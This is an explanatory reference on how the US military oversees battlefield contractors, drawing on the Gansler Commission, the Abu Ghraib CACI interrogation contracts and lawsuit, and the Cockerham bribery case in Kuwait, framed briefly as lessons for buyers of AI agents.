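# Government Oversight of Battlefield Contractors: The Gansler Commission and Its Lessons for Buyers of AI Agents

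## How the US government supervises a contractor in a war zone

The United States military pays private companies to do much of the work that keeps an army in the field. In Iraq and Afghanistan these companies cooked meals, washed uniforms, drove supply convoys, guarded bases, put up buildings, interpreted for combat units and sometimes interrogated prisoners. The Congressional Research Service's *Training the Military to Manage Contractors During Expeditionary Operations* (2008) traces hired transport, medical care and engineering from the Revolutionary War to Vietnam. The military's use of contractors grew after the Cold War, when budget cuts removed many of its own logistics troops and the Pentagon hired companies to fill the gap. In July 2008 it had 200,000 contractor personnel and 180,000 people in uniform in Iraq and Afghanistan. In October 2011 Afghanistan still had almost as many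 contractor personnel (101,789) as troops (about 104,900), according to *Operational Contract Support* (2012) by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit agency of Congress.

A cook on a contract answers to an employer, not to a commander as a soldier does, and the employer owes the government only what the contract contains. The government therefore supervises by checking work against the contract and getting the company to fix what falls short. The Pentagon calls the employees and service members whose job is to buy and manage contracts its acquisition workforce. *Urgent Reform Required* (2007), the report of the Commission on Army Acquisition and Program Management in Expeditionary Operations, documented how few of them the Army had. Most people call it the Gansler Commission, after its chairman Jacques Gansler, a former under secretary of defence. Supervision is also difficult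 for any other buyer whose own staff cannot easily check the work it pays for, which now includes organisations that buy AI agents (AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks by taking actions themselves, such as running software or sending messages).

### A dining hall, from need to close-out

Suppose a brigade moves into a new base and needs hot meals for two thousand soldiers. The brigade, finance staff, contracting staff and the company supplying the meals all have a role in the contract.

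The brigade's staff first decide what service they need and describe it in a statement of work, including how many meals to serve, at what hours, and to what standard of cleanliness. Nobody can later hold the company to something the contract leaves out. Finance staff then certify that there is money to pay for the service.

The package goes to a contracting officer, the official with legal authority to sign, change and end a government contract, who is called the procuring contracting officer at this stage. This officer asks companies for proposals, compares them, makes sure that the deal is lawful and that funds are available, and signs with the winner. For anything but simple purchases, the Pentagon now largely lets companies propose their own way of meeting the need and picks the best value, instead of specifying every step of a job and taking the lowest bid. The Gansler Commission noted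 that this takes more and better staff on the buying side. Contracting also moves faster in a war zone. Newly arrived contracting officers had to get used to running a $50 million competition in six weeks, when six months would have counted as very quick at home.

Post-award contract management covers inspecting and accepting the work, paying for it, correcting problems and closing out the contract. The commission counted more than 70 separate functions in it. The contracting officer may keep these or delegate them to the Defense Contract Management Agency (DCMA), the Pentagon agency that administers contracts after award, mainly for weapons. In Afghanistan, DCMA administered contracts under LOGCAP, the Army's large programme for feeding, housing and supplying deployed troops, so a DCMA team would have overseen a LOGCAP dining hall. An administrative contracting officer usually leads such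 a team, deals with the company, and watches its costs and business systems. A quality assurance representative measures the company's performance against the contract's standards and issues deficiency reports. A property administrator tracks government equipment held by the company, which in a dining hall might include ovens and refrigerators. The team could also consult DCMA specialists in food service, electrical engineering and fire safety.

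A dining hall outside this arrangement gets much less supervision. The contracting officer who awarded the contract remains responsible for all of it and, as GAO pointed out, often works far from the base.

The contracting officer appoints a contracting officer's representative (COR) to watch the work in the dining hall. The COR is often a soldier with another main job and usually comes from the unit that uses the service. The COR checks the kitchen's work against the contract, keeps a record, and accepts the service on the government's behalf. The company sends an invoice and the finance office pays it. If the serving line opens late all week, the COR reports this to the DCMA team or, where there is none, to the contracting officer, who can take it up with the company. After the last meal, the COR completes the file, and the contracting staff settle the final accounts and close out the contract.

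### Why the commander cannot simply give orders

Suppose the brigade commander wants the hall to open at four in the morning, before a patrol goes out, but the contract doesn't include those hours. The commander can order any soldier on the base to be up at four, but has no authority to order the company to do anything that would change the contract.

Under *Subpart 1.6* of the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the rulebook for federal purchasing, the head of an agency holds the power to contract and delegates it downward. Only contracting officers may sign contracts. Each has a written appointment that states any limits on their authority, and they cannot bind the government beyond those limits. Military rank confers none of this power, so a fairly junior officer with an appointment can add a breakfast shift to a contract when a general without one cannot.

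In Iraq in 2007, command authority ran from Admiral William Fallon at Central Command to General David Petraeus, who commanded the multinational force, and then to Major General Darryl Scott. Scott headed the Joint Contracting Command–Iraq/Afghanistan, which awarded many of the contracts made inside the two war zones. Contracting authority ran separately, from the head of the agency through its senior acquisition executive. Scott's command was in both chains, but many other buyers in Iraq were not. The Army alone had three separate contracting chains there, and the Gansler Commission reported that only about half of the contracts in theatre came under Petraeus, so a base commander with a complaint might first have to find out which office was responsible for the contract.

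Separating contracting authority from military command has good reasons behind it. Contracting officers must ensure that spending is lawful and that companies are treated fairly and equally, which would soon become impossible if every military officer could expand a contract verbally. The separation also lets the company know whose instructions it can safely follow. However, it causes delays and leaves commanders dependent on services they don't control.

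The government applies this distinction even to informal orders. Suppose a captain tells the kitchen manager to start serving a fourth meal, and the manager does. This is an unauthorised commitment, and the only reason it does not bind the government is that the captain had no authority to make it. The company is paid only if a senior contracting official later ratifies the deal. For that, the government must have received a benefit, the price must be fair, the contract must be one that a contracting officer could have made, and the funds must have been available when the captain gave the order.

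The commander has even less control if the company has hired another firm to staff the kitchen. The U.S. Army's *Multi-Service Tactics, Techniques, and Procedures for Operational Contract Support* (2025) explains that the government has a direct contractual relationship, called privity of contract, only with the main contractor, so even the contracting officer cannot direct a subcontractor. There is a narrow exception for emergency security and force protection on a base that the United States controls. The usual remedy is a clause that requires the main contractor to impose the government's rules on the firms below it.

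Joint doctrine, set out in the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Operational Contract Support* (2019), makes planning for contracted support mainly an operational job for commanders and their staffs. No single organisation controls all of it in a joint operation. The unit states the need at the start and later supplies the contracting officer's representative (COR). It can't change the contract, so it influences the company mainly through the COR's reports.

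### What a COR may and may not do

The contracting officer gives a COR authority in a letter of designation and sends a copy to the company. The letter states how far the COR may act for the contracting officer and for how long. It also states that the COR may not pass this authority on to anyone else and may be personally liable for unauthorised acts.

Within those bounds a COR may watch the work daily, carry out quality reviews, judge technical performance and keep the file. GAO found that CORs in Afghanistan also drafted statements of work and prepared funding papers. A COR has no authority to make commitments or changes that affect price, quality, quantity, delivery or any other contract term, and must not direct the company to act in conflict with the contract's terms. A COR also may not waive a delivery date or end the company's right to proceed. In the dining hall, the COR can tell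 the manager that the food is colder than the contract allows, and can report it, but cannot accept cold food at a discount or ask for sandwiches instead.

The Department of War's (formerly Department of Defense's) *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 1* sets out the Pentagon's current procedure. Since 1 February 2026, contracting officers have had to designate a contracting officer's representative (COR) for every service contract within three business days of award, unless the job is simple, the purchase uses simplified procedures and the officer records why no COR is needed. Contractor employees can never serve as CORs. The contracting officer must review the COR's file within six months and then yearly, and must give feedback to the COR's supervisor, which is sensible because the supervisor is usually someone in the unit with other priorities.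 The memorandum also switched the Pentagon to a shorter version of the FAR text, which appears in the Department of Energy's *Part 1* (2025) and leaves the limits on CORs unchanged. The public could comment on a permanent version until 23 July 2026, according to the SBA Office of Advocacy (2026).

All of these rules depend on a COR having the time and knowledge to do the job. Both versions of the FAR require CORs to have suitable training and experience, but CORs in the two wars often lacked them. Oversight still fell to them because most of the acquisition workforce did not deploy, as the Congressional Research Service observed, and troops in the field ended up managing contractors.

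### Why a meal can be harder to check than a tank

The US government had long experience buying weapons but still had trouble supervising a contractor's kitchen in a war zone. The Gansler Commission explained why by comparing such work with the purchase of a tank. Before the Army signs a contract for a tank, large staffs of armour officers, engineers and logisticians spend years writing detailed design and performance specifications, with help from tank builders and outside experts. The company then builds the tank in a US factory, where DCMA employees monitor production on site. As problems surface over the years, the two sides change the contract to deal with them.

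A unit that needs meals in a war zone has none of this. The meals must reach the unit wherever it is, in the right quantity and possibly under fire, and nobody has years to define the requirement. The unit takes its request to a contracting office, whose staff may know a lot about contracts but little about catering. The commission found that after a contract was awarded, no trained people were on hand to check that the company was doing the work.

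Weapons contracts go wrong too, and in one respect a dining hall is easier to check than a tank, because two thousand people eat there three times a day and will complain if the food is cold. But diners cannot see the temperature of the storeroom or the number of meals on the invoice. An inspector can also measure a tank's armour again a month later but cannot examine a meal that someone has eaten, so whoever checks a service usually has to be there while it happens. The commission heard of cases in which officials struggled to establish whether a contractor had performed at all, such as an urgent job on a power station. If nobody is there to monitor such a job, only the contractor knows whether someone is sabotaging it every night.

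Most inspection staff worked in factories. Under the peacetime model, contracting offices delegated weapons contracts to DCMA, whose staff worked inside the manufacturers' plants. The offices seldom delegated contracts for running bases, which were normally the responsibility of the installation's commander, with DCMA helping on request. But spending was shifting toward services. The Pentagon's service contracts grew 72 percent, from $82.3 billion in fiscal year 1996 to $141.2 billion in 2005.

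### The cuts of the 1990s

Over the decade before the wars, the Pentagon had also cut much of its inspection and contracting staff. After the Soviet collapse, officials expected smaller budgets, slower buying, and better management and technology that would let fewer people do the work. In the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 1996, Congress required the Pentagon to cut its acquisition workforce by 25 percent by the end of fiscal year 2000. According to the Gansler Commission, the workforce shrank faster after the act, just as the procurement budget began to rise sharply.

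The civilian staff of the Defense Contract Management Agency (DCMA), counting the command that preceded it, fell 59 percent, from 23,960 in fiscal year 1990 to 9,899 at the time of the commission's report. The agency had absorbed the military services' professional contract managers when it was founded, so there was no second pool of them to draw on. The remaining staff oversaw 360,000 prime contracts worth $900 billion, or about 36 contracts and $91 million per employee, including clerks and managers.

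Most of the decline in the Army's contracting staff came before the 1996 act could have had much effect. The staff shrank from about 10,000 in 1990 to about 5,500 in 1996, then stayed roughly level. These figures are uncertain, however. The Army Materiel Command, which buys the Army's major systems, counted 3,905 contracting staff in fiscal year 1995 and 2,070 in 2006, a fall of 47 percent (the commission reported 53 percent, which is the share that remained). Yet the Army's total supposedly held roughly steady for most of that period. Transfers between commands might explain the difference, but the commission complained that it could not get consistent data on the Army's contracting profession. Without such data, the Army would have had difficulty noticing that it was running out of people to supervise contractors.

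### Oversight capacity as three factors

Headcount alone does not reveal how many faults a buyer will catch. A base might have plenty of CORs who cannot tell a good kitchen from a bad one, or one excellent COR whose reports nobody acts on. It helps to split oversight capacity, a buyer's ability to inspect work, recognise defects and get them corrected, into three factors and multiply them:

share of defects corrected = share of work inspected × chance that the inspector recognises a defect × chance that a reported defect gets corrected

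The first factor depends largely on how many inspectors there are and whether they can reach the work. The second depends on in-house expertise, meaning the knowledge of the buyer's own staff. The third depends on the contracting officer, who alone can enforce or change the contract, and on how much attention that officer can spare.

Suppose a dining contract has 100 defects in a year, and the COR inspects 20 percent of the work, which contains 20 of them. If the COR recognises and reports half of those, and the company corrects 80 percent of the 10 reported, then 8 defects are corrected and 92 remain, even though none of the three rates looks disastrous by itself.

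The formula is a simplification made for this reference, and the figures in the example are invented. It assumes that defects are spread evenly over inspected and uninspected work. A COR who goes straight to the most likely trouble spots will do better than 8 percent, and one whose visits the kitchen can predict will do worse. The formula also assumes that every defect is equally likely to be recognised, that the inspector reports every defect recognised, and that every reported defect is equally likely to be corrected. It counts a dirty tray and a case of food poisoning as one defect each. It leaves out corrections that happen without an inspector, through the company's quality control or a diner's complaint. It also leaves out deterrence, which may be the largest omission, since a company that expects inspection may make fewer mistakes.

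Because the three factors are multiplied, no defects get corrected if any one of them is zero. With recognition at 50 percent and correction at 80, a COR who inspected every meal would still get only 40 percent of defects corrected. Each added percentage point helps most in the lowest factor. In the example, ten more points of inspection raise the result from 8 to 12 percent, while ten more points of recognition raise it to 9.6 percent and ten more of correction raise it to 9. This comparison ignores cost, and a week's training in food safety may be a good deal cheaper than another COR.

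## Hired interrogators at Abu Ghraib, 2003–2004

Abu Ghraib is a prison west of Baghdad where the US Army held thousands of Iraqis after the 2003 invasion. From October to December 2003, American soldiers there stripped detainees, sexually assaulted some of them and used dogs to terrify them. The photographs reached the press in April 2004. Some of the prison's interrogators were civilians employed by CACI, a Virginia company. Their work was much harder to check than a kitchen contractor's. The official who had signed for it was in Arizona and worked for the Department of the Interior, which mainly manages public land.

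Two Army generals, George Fay and Anthony Jones, investigated military intelligence's role in the scandal and reported in August 2004. They also concluded that problems with the contracts had contributed to the abuse at the prison.

### Buying interrogators through a computer-services agreement

The Army was short of interrogators in Iraq, so Combined Joint Task Force-7, the headquarters commanding coalition forces there, turned to the Interior Department's National Business Center. According to Government Executive's *Bad to Worse* (2004), the centre was a fee-for-service contracting shop that other agencies paid to do their buying. It already had an agreement with CACI for information technology, under a contract that the General Services Administration, the government's central purchasing agency, had negotiated in advance so that agencies could order quickly. The Army supplied the money,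 Interior placed the orders, and CACI's interrogators began arriving at Abu Ghraib in September 2003.

*Contracting intelligence*, from the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists (ICIJ), reports eleven work orders worth $66.2 million. The underlying contract was for computer services, but the tasks included debriefing people and writing intelligence reports. GAO's *Interagency Contracting* (2005) concluded that Interior had issued orders outside the contract's scope. That broke competition rules, since no other company had had a chance to bid for the interrogation work. Interior's inspector general had reached a similar conclusion in July 2004 and thought the fees were part of the problem. Because the contracting office depended on its customers' fees, it had a reason to get around any rule that would send them elsewhere.

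Interior kept buying for the Pentagon after the scandal, and its contracting centres completed $1.7 billion of these deals in fiscal year 2005. The two departments' inspectors general examined 49 contracting actions from that year. Nextgov's *IGs fault Interior for handling of DOD business* (2007) reports that 34 had deficiencies such as improper contracts or poor administration, and 19 potentially violated the law against using expired funds. The 49 actions were a small part of the $1.7 billion, but they show that weak contract administration was still occurring a year after Abu Ghraib.

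Using the wrong kind of contract also made the interrogators harder to supervise. An agreement for computer services contains nothing about how to treat a prisoner, so any standard for the work had to come from the orders. The people who should have written those standards left much of the job to the seller, CACI. GAO found that the company had taken on parts of the buying process that belong to the government and had served as "a conduit for information" between the Army and Interior. The auditors saw this as a conflict of interest, since a company that helps describe a job can shape the description to its own advantage.

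Finding the contract took some effort. When the Center for Public Integrity (2004), a journalism organisation, first published its survey of contracts in Iraq and Afghanistan in October 2003, CACI was on none of the lists the Army had supplied. The reporters thought this might be because so many agencies were involved in the deal.

### Who was supposed to be watching

The contracting officer was more than seven thousand miles away. A good COR at the prison might have made up for the distance, but Fay and Jones found none on site. A small number of CORs had to cover contractors with a hundred or more employees, sometimes in several places, and could at best keep up with the paperwork. The generals concluded that nobody had credibly overseen the contractors' performance at Abu Ghraib. GAO added that most of the Army officials responsible for oversight knew little about contracting and were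 unaware of their basic duties. CACI sent its invoices directly to Interior, whose staff paid them without ever having seen the work.

Supervision therefore fell to whichever soldiers were nearby. Captain Carolyn Wood, who ran interrogation operations at the prison, told the investigators that she had received no guidance on how to use CACI's people. Her main contact on the subject was CACI's site manager, who later testified that he spoke with her almost daily about his interrogators' qualifications and gave his opinion on which CACI employees should be promoted to interrogator.

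On paper, the interrogators came under military command. A CACI work order placed them under the direction and control of the unit's military intelligence chain of command, and an organisation chart put them in "Tiger Teams" with soldiers, under a military section leader. Soldiers at the prison described something different. Several told Fay's investigators that CACI employees seemed to be supervising them, and one chart listed a CACI employee as head of a section with soldiers beneath him. In the Fourth Circuit's *Al Shimari v. CACI Premier Technology* (2026), a federal appeals court reviewing a lawsuit by former detainees described the result as a "command vacuum", in which CACI employees directed military police on interrogation tactics. (The court later reversed its judgment for the detainees, on other grounds.)

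The government had not properly screened the interrogators either. The contract required them to obtain security clearances, but a clearance is a judgment about trustworthiness with secrets and has little to do with skill at questioning prisoners. CACI did the hiring from its headquarters, and its internal communications included concerns that many of the people it was sending were not adequately qualified. The Army's inspector general checked 31 contract interrogators and found that 11 had no formal training in military interrogation. The Center for Public Integrity reported that neither the Army nor CACI had required it. When the inspector general asked for proof of a training programme, the records began in May 2004, after the photographs came out.

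An interrogator who had not taken a military course was not necessarily incompetent or abusive, and CACI's employees did receive some instruction on arrival. In a sworn statement summarised in the ACLU's *Fay Report Annex* (2004), the company's site manager described training at the prison on the interrogation rules of engagement. He also mentioned a code of conduct for operations in Iraq, but it was dated 22 November 2003, when the abuse was already well under way. In another statement, a CACI interrogator who arrived in September said that he had no Geneva Convention training on detainees until a week later, and that he saw no abuse.

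### Would more CORs have helped?

Inspection was the first of the three factors in oversight capacity to fail. When the interrogators started work, no one at the prison had both the job of checking that they met the contract's terms and the time to do it. Fay and Jones therefore called for a properly trained contracting officer's representative (COR) on site.

But plenty of people were around to watch the hired interrogators. Soldiers sat in the same teams, and Captain Wood discussed the interrogators with the site manager almost every day. These people had no standard to judge the work by, because they had not been told what the contract required and the Army's own rules kept changing. The headquarters in Baghdad issued one interrogation policy in September 2003 and a narrower one in October, after Central Command objected to the first, and Fay found confusion at the prison about which techniques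 were allowed. A soldier who saw an interrogator tell a guard to keep a detainee awake, or to bring a dog, might not have known whether this was a breach. Recognition of breaches was therefore weak too, and adding people who were no better at it would have raised the number of incidents seen much more than the number reported.

A trained COR who arrived in October 2003 would probably have noticed within days that training records were missing and that a chart showed soldiers working under a contractor. These failures mattered, and a COR could have reported them without knowing anything about interrogation. Stopping abuse on a night shift would have been much harder. The COR would probably have come from the military intelligence brigade that wanted the information, and would have had to report on colleagues and on methods that some superiors tolerated. The report would then have gone to the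 contracting officer in Arizona, who had ordered the work through a computer-services agreement.

The people who did report concerns went outside the contract. In January 2004 Joseph Darby, a military policeman, gave a disc of the photographs to the Army's criminal investigators, and the Army opened its inquiries within days. Torin Nelson, a CACI interrogator, also told those investigators about conduct that worried him, and afterwards spoke to his site manager about possible retaliation. Correction came fairly quickly once a report reached someone with the power to act.

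According to the Fourth Circuit, reports of detainee abuse reached CACI's Virginia headquarters in October 2003, and the company took no steps to stop it. A buyer who can't be present may benefit more from firmly requiring the seller to pass on such reports than from adding another part-time contracting officer's representative, provided that someone on the buyer's side knows what to do with them. The seller's internal checks can also be compromised. Nelson testified that the site manager and his assistant were responsible for ensuring that CACI's staff followed its code of conduct. Major General Antonio Taguba, who led the Army's first investigation, found that the assistant had told military police to set conditions for interrogations, knowing that his instructions amounted to physical abuse.

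### The Army's own failures

Most of the people who abused detainees at Abu Ghraib were soldiers, whom the Army could order, discipline and court-martial without any contract, so the scandal was not mainly about contracting. Fay and Jones put the main blame on the misconduct of a small group of soldiers and civilians, poor discipline in the intelligence brigade, and leadership failures at several levels above it. Taguba found friction and no clear division of responsibility between the commanders of the military police and military intelligence brigades. The headquarters over both brigades had about a third of its authorised staff.

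If the Army could not stop guards in its own chain of command from abusing prisoners, a well-run interrogation contract would not have stopped them either. The contract failure did more limited damage by putting civilians whom nobody had properly vetted next to young guards and leaving those guards unsure whether a civilian's instruction was an order. Some guards abused prisoners without prompting from an interrogator, so better contract supervision could have prevented only part of the abuse. The investigations give no way to measure how large a part.

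Military courts convicted eleven soldiers, but prosecutors never charged any of the three CACI employees accused by Fay's team. Government Executive reported that the team alleged the three had abused detainees and in some cases refused to follow orders from military personnel, and that it recommended the Army's general counsel consider referring them to the Justice Department.

### CACI's defence and the question of control

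In 2008 a group of former detainees sued CACI under the Alien Tort Statute, a 1789 law that lets foreigners bring certain claims in US courts for violations of international law. The three whose claims reached a jury, Suhail Al Shimari, Salah Al-Ejaili and Asa'ad Al-Zuba'e, argued that CACI's interrogators had conspired with military police to "soften up" detainees before questioning. They did not allege that CACI's employees had touched them. A first trial in April 2024 ended with a hung jury. In November 2024 a second jury found that CACI had conspired to commit torture and cruel, inhuman and degrading treatment. It awarded each man $3 million in compensation and $11 million in punitive damages, for a total of $42 million.

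The nine interrogators and interpreters who had helped question the three men denied that the abuse had occurred. CACI argued that the evidence showed no agreement between its staff and the guards, and that the government had never accused it of breaching the contract. It also complained that secrecy had badly damaged its defence, because the government withheld the interrogators' names and the interrogation records, and the jury heard those witnesses only through telephone depositions under pseudonyms. The appeals court agreed that this had put CACI at a disadvantage, but not one serious enough to justify dismissing the case.

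CACI's main argument was that the Army had taken control of the interrogators' work, and under the "borrowed servant" rule an employer can escape liability for a worker's acts in that situation. CACI's evidence included the work order, the charts and the government's written answer that CACI interrogators were subject to military direction. During deliberations the jurors asked whether control meant "full control or some control". The judge told them to decide whether the Army alone, or both the Army and CACI, had the power to control the interrogation work when the alleged abuse took place. The jury rejected CACI's defence, which is consistent with a finding that the two shared control.

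In March 2026 the Fourth Circuit upheld the verdict by two votes to one. It had ruled in 2016 that a lower court had to consider who was actually in charge, not just who had formal control. It now found enough evidence for a reasonable jury to conclude that CACI kept some real control over its people, though it did not find that the Army lacked control. The site manager had reviewed their qualifications, watched "quite a few" interrogations and read some of their plans and reports, and he said he would have stopped any physical abuse he saw. The court also denied CACI the government's immunity because the company had not shown that the government authorised the specific conduct at issue.

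The D.C. Circuit, another federal appeals court, had reached a different result on nearly the same facts. In *Saleh v. Titan* (2009), it threw out claims by other Iraqis over abuse at Abu Ghraib, holding that people cannot bring tort claims against a contractor over its part in combat activities where the military "retains command authority". Under that test, the formal chain of command matters a great deal, even if nobody was using it. A buyer that writes itself into the chain of command and then fails to supervise can end up protecting the seller from liability.

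In June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled in *Cisco Systems v. Doe* that judges cannot use the Alien Tort Statute to allow new kinds of lawsuit over breaches of international norms. On 28 August the Fourth Circuit reversed the detainees' judgment against CACI and ordered the lower court to dismiss the case, according to Transnational Litigation Blog's *Fallout from Cisco in Human Rights Cases, Part I* (2026). The Fourth Circuit based its ruling on whether the detainees could sue and did not reassess the evidence about control. On 30 November their lawyers asked the Supreme Court to restore the verdict, according to the Center for Constitutional Rights' *Iraqis Tortured at Abu Ghraib Ask Supreme Court to Restore Historic Verdict* (2026).

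The United States had hired the interrogators and was supposed to be commanding them, but it was already out of the case. CACI had tried to make the government share the cost of any judgment, and the Fourth Circuit held in March that sovereign immunity protected the government.

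## Bribery at the Army contracting office in Kuwait, 2004–2007

Several Army contracting officers took bribes at Camp Arifjan in Kuwait, the Army's main supply base for the war in Iraq. They worked on site, unlike the contracting officer for the interrogators at Abu Ghraib, who was in Arizona and never saw the interrogators' work. One of the officers who took bribes, Major John Cockerham, served at Camp Arifjan from the end of June 2004 to late December 2005 and later admitted receiving more than $9 million from companies that wanted Army contracts.

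### How the water contracts worked

Cockerham bought bottled water through blanket purchase agreements. Such an agreement fixes a price with a company and lets the Army order as much as it needs up to a limit, which for water was $10 million per company. This suits a war zone because the Army doesn't have to hold a new competition each time a camp runs short. But once a company has an agreement, its income depends on how often one official places an order.

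According to the Department of Justice's indictment, *United States of America v. John Cockerham, Jr* (2007), Cockerham rigged the bidding so that a company that paid him was sure to get an agreement, then placed orders with it. The companies paid either a flat fee or a "residual", a set amount for each unit they delivered. Prosecutors traced about $6.2 million in payments to three contractors and put the total at about $9.6 million.

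The limit on an agreement was a weak check, because Cockerham could change it. In December 2004 he raised one company's limit from $1 million to $10 million with a single modification, and the following September he placed two orders of $4.6 million with that company on the same day. Between 15 October and 20 December 2005, he placed three orders with another company under one agreement that add up to $12.1 million, which is more than the $10 million limit. The indictment includes no explanation for this, though there may have been another modification. Anyone else who added up the orders would have had reason to question him.

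Cockerham avoided taking the cash himself by telling the companies to pay his relatives. His sister, Carolyn Blake, moved to Kuwait and accepted more than $3 million, planning to keep a tenth of it. His wife, Melissa, flew in from Texas and put $1.4 million in safe deposit boxes in Kuwait and Dubai. Cockerham also had a water contractor pay another major, named Bowie, who used a sham consulting agreement to hide four payments of $100,000, according to the U.S. Army's *Judge sentences retired major for contract fraud in Kuwait*.

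### How investigators caught him

The Army began auditing its contracts in the region in 2005, when deployed commanders were also asking for more investigators and auditors. Thompson and Condon (2007), in *Accountability During Contingency Operations*, their testimony to a House committee, described how the Army's criminal investigators then opened a fraud office in Kuwait in 2006. (Ross Thompson was a lieutenant general and Kathryn Condon a senior civilian official, and both worked on Army purchasing.)

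In December 2006, a year after Cockerham left Kuwait, agents searched his home on an Army post in Texas. He and his wife admitted taking $1 million. Agents also found handwritten ledgers with coded entries for sums of up to $2 million, according to a September 2007 press investigation that CorpWatch republished as *Graft in Military Contracts Spread From Base*. Cockerham had carefully recorded how much each company paid and which relative collected the money.

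The family then tried to hide the bribery. In January 2007 Cockerham told his sister to "get rid of everything" and told contractors to describe the bribes as loans. Blake told investigators that the money was donations to a ministry she planned to start. Cockerham's niece, Nyree Pettaway, flew to Kuwait, collected $3 million in cash from Blake and passed it to others to hold.

Agents arrested the couple in July 2007. Cockerham first pleaded not guilty, then pleaded guilty in January 2008 to bribery, conspiracy and money laundering. In December 2009 a judge sentenced him to 210 months in prison and ordered him to repay $9.6 million, according to the Department of Justice's *Army Officer, Wife and Relatives Sentenced in Bribery and Money Laundering Scheme* (2009). Blake received 70 months, Melissa Cockerham 41, and Pettaway a year and a day. By then the government had recovered a little over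 $3 million.

The bribery continued after Cockerham went home. Major James Momon took over his duties and agreed to accept about $5.8 million from contractors, according to the Department of Justice. Courthouse News reported that Momon later testified that Cockerham and another officer, Eddie Pressley, had recruited him. The Department of Justice's *Former Army Major Sentenced to Prison in Bribery and Money Laundering Scheme* reports that 17 people had pleaded guilty or been convicted by the time a judge sentenced Pressley to 144 months. Major Gloria Davis, also a former contracting officer in Kuwait, admitted in December 2006 to taking at least $225,000 and died by suicide the next day.

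### Two dozen people and $930 million

Kristine Orr, an Army contracting specialist, went to Kuwait in October 2007 to review the office's contracts and stayed on as a member of its staff. Orr (2008), in *Organizational Analysis of the United States Army Contracting Command-Kuwait*, reports that the office had 17 people in fiscal year 2002, who committed $177 million to support 1,500 soldiers. In fiscal year 2006 it had 24 people, who committed $930 million to support 30,000. The amount committed per person rose from about $10 million to about $39 million. Few of the staff were experienced, and Bryon Young, the director of the agency that ran the office, called them a "B team".

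Some of the extra work resulted from accusations of overcharging and fraud against KBR, the main LOGCAP contractor. Under public pressure, the Pentagon shifted services from LOGCAP to contracts with local firms. LOGCAP work in Kuwait fell from more than $1.4 billion in fiscal year 2004 to just under $200 million in 2008. Orr writes that much of the shifted work went straight to the Kuwait office, while the Defense Contract Management Agency (DCMA) was also doing less there.

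An office of that size had trouble dividing up its work. Army officials told the press that ideally at least three contracting officers should handle each purchase, with one taking the request and seeking bids, another awarding the contract, and a third overseeing delivery. At Camp Arifjan one officer did all three jobs. There were no auditors on the base, and Washington reviewed only contracts worth more than $500,000, when most were for about $100,000. The threshold can't fully explain the lack of scrutiny, because most of the water orders in the indictment were well above it. Perhaps an order under an existing agreement did not count as a new contract, or perhaps someone did review the orders and thought it normal for an army in a desert to buy so much water.

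When review teams arrived in 2007, they found about 750 unpaid or unprocessed claims, worth more than $65 million, and over 13,000 contract actions that nobody had closed out. Some contract files had no proper record that goods had arrived, and other files were missing. In July 2007 only about a quarter of the service contracts had a trained and appointed contracting officer's representative (COR).

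The Army also began reviewing a sample of the roughly 6,000 contracts the office had awarded since fiscal year 2003. At a December 2007 Senate hearing on the Gansler Commission's report, Army officials testified that the review had so far found no additional fraud. That offers little reassurance, because a cash bribe to an official's sister would not appear in a contract file, and irregularities are hard to find when records do not exist.

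### The Army appoints a commission

Army Secretary Francis Harvey ordered corrective action after a briefing in February 2007, and in April the Army began reorganising the Kuwait office and installing new leaders. In August, the month Cockerham was indicted, Harvey's successor, Pete Geren, set up a task force under Thompson and Condon to deal with current contracts, and a commission to work out how the Army should buy things in future wars. Orr says Geren created the commission mainly because of the Kuwait crisis. An Army statement, *Army accepts Gansler Commission report on contracting; commits to action* (Boyce, 2007), dates Gansler's appointment as chairman to 12 September.

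The commission had 45 days to do its work, and Gansler told the Senate that current fraud was outside its remit, so the fraud figures take up only a short passage in a report mainly about staffing and organisation. They still became one of its most quoted findings, because they seemed to show that a lack of trained staff leads to fraud.

### What the fraud figures count

The Army's criminal investigators gave the Gansler Commission a list of 78 open cases of contract fraud in Iraq, Kuwait and Afghanistan. The Army accounted for 77 of them and the Air Force for one, although the Air Force supplied 70 percent of the contracting personnel and the Army only 28 percent. The commission concluded that the Air Force's thorough training in contracting "helps to prevent opportunistic, fraudulent behavior".

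Taken at face value, the figures put the Army's rate of cases, relative to its share of staff, at about 190 times the Air Force's. A gap that wide is reason to doubt the comparison, and the commission's breakdown of the suspects shows one problem with it. The 78 cases involved 103 people, 96 of them from the Army. Only 18 of those 96 were contracting officers. Another 21 were CORs, and 57 had other roles, such as comptrollers, technical advisers and members of the boards that choose winning bids. Most of these other 78 people had contract duties on top of another job. The Army supplied most of the troops on the ground, so it presumably also supplied most of the people with such duties, however many contracting officers the Air Force sent. The Army's 28 percent share of staff is therefore the wrong base for four-fifths of its suspects.

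The commission also pointed out that most of the Army suspects had little training in contracting. This means little without knowing how many people with little training had contract duties, and the commission did not give that number. If the Army had more than about four CORs and others with contract duties for every contracting officer, then contracting officers, who were supposed to be trained, were more likely than the others to be under investigation.

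A sizeable gap remains after accounting for the first objection. Counting only contracting officers leaves 18 Army suspects. The commission did not give the jobs of the seven suspects from outside the Army, but even if all seven were Air Force contracting officers, the Army's rate would still be about six times higher.

Army control of the Kuwait office explains some of what remains. The commission's text gives the 70 percent for Iraq and Afghanistan, although its table lists Iraq and Kuwait. The figure looks like the staffing of the Joint Contracting Command–Iraq/Afghanistan, which was about two-thirds Air Force. The Kuwait office was separate, with an Army commander and a mostly Army staff, and Thompson and Condon testified that the worst cases originated there. If the 28 percent leaves out Kuwait, the calculation includes the office's suspects but not its honest employees. The joint command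 had 171 people with authority to sign contracts, so an Army share of 28 percent would be about 48 people. Adding two dozen from Kuwait would cut the Army's rate by about a third.

The cases in Kuwait were also connected. Cockerham arranged Bowie's payments and helped recruit Momon, and the officers took money from some of the same companies. One corrupt office can produce several Army suspects this way, but the calculation counts each as separate evidence about the Army's training. Air Force officers in Baghdad had much less chance to join, whatever their training. A fairer test would compare Army and Air Force contracting officers inside the joint command, where they worked under the same rules, but the commission did not break down its cases by office.

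A smaller doubt is that these were open investigations, so some of the 96 may have done nothing wrong. Another is that the list came from the Army's investigators, and the Air Force's own investigators may have had cases that never reached the commission.

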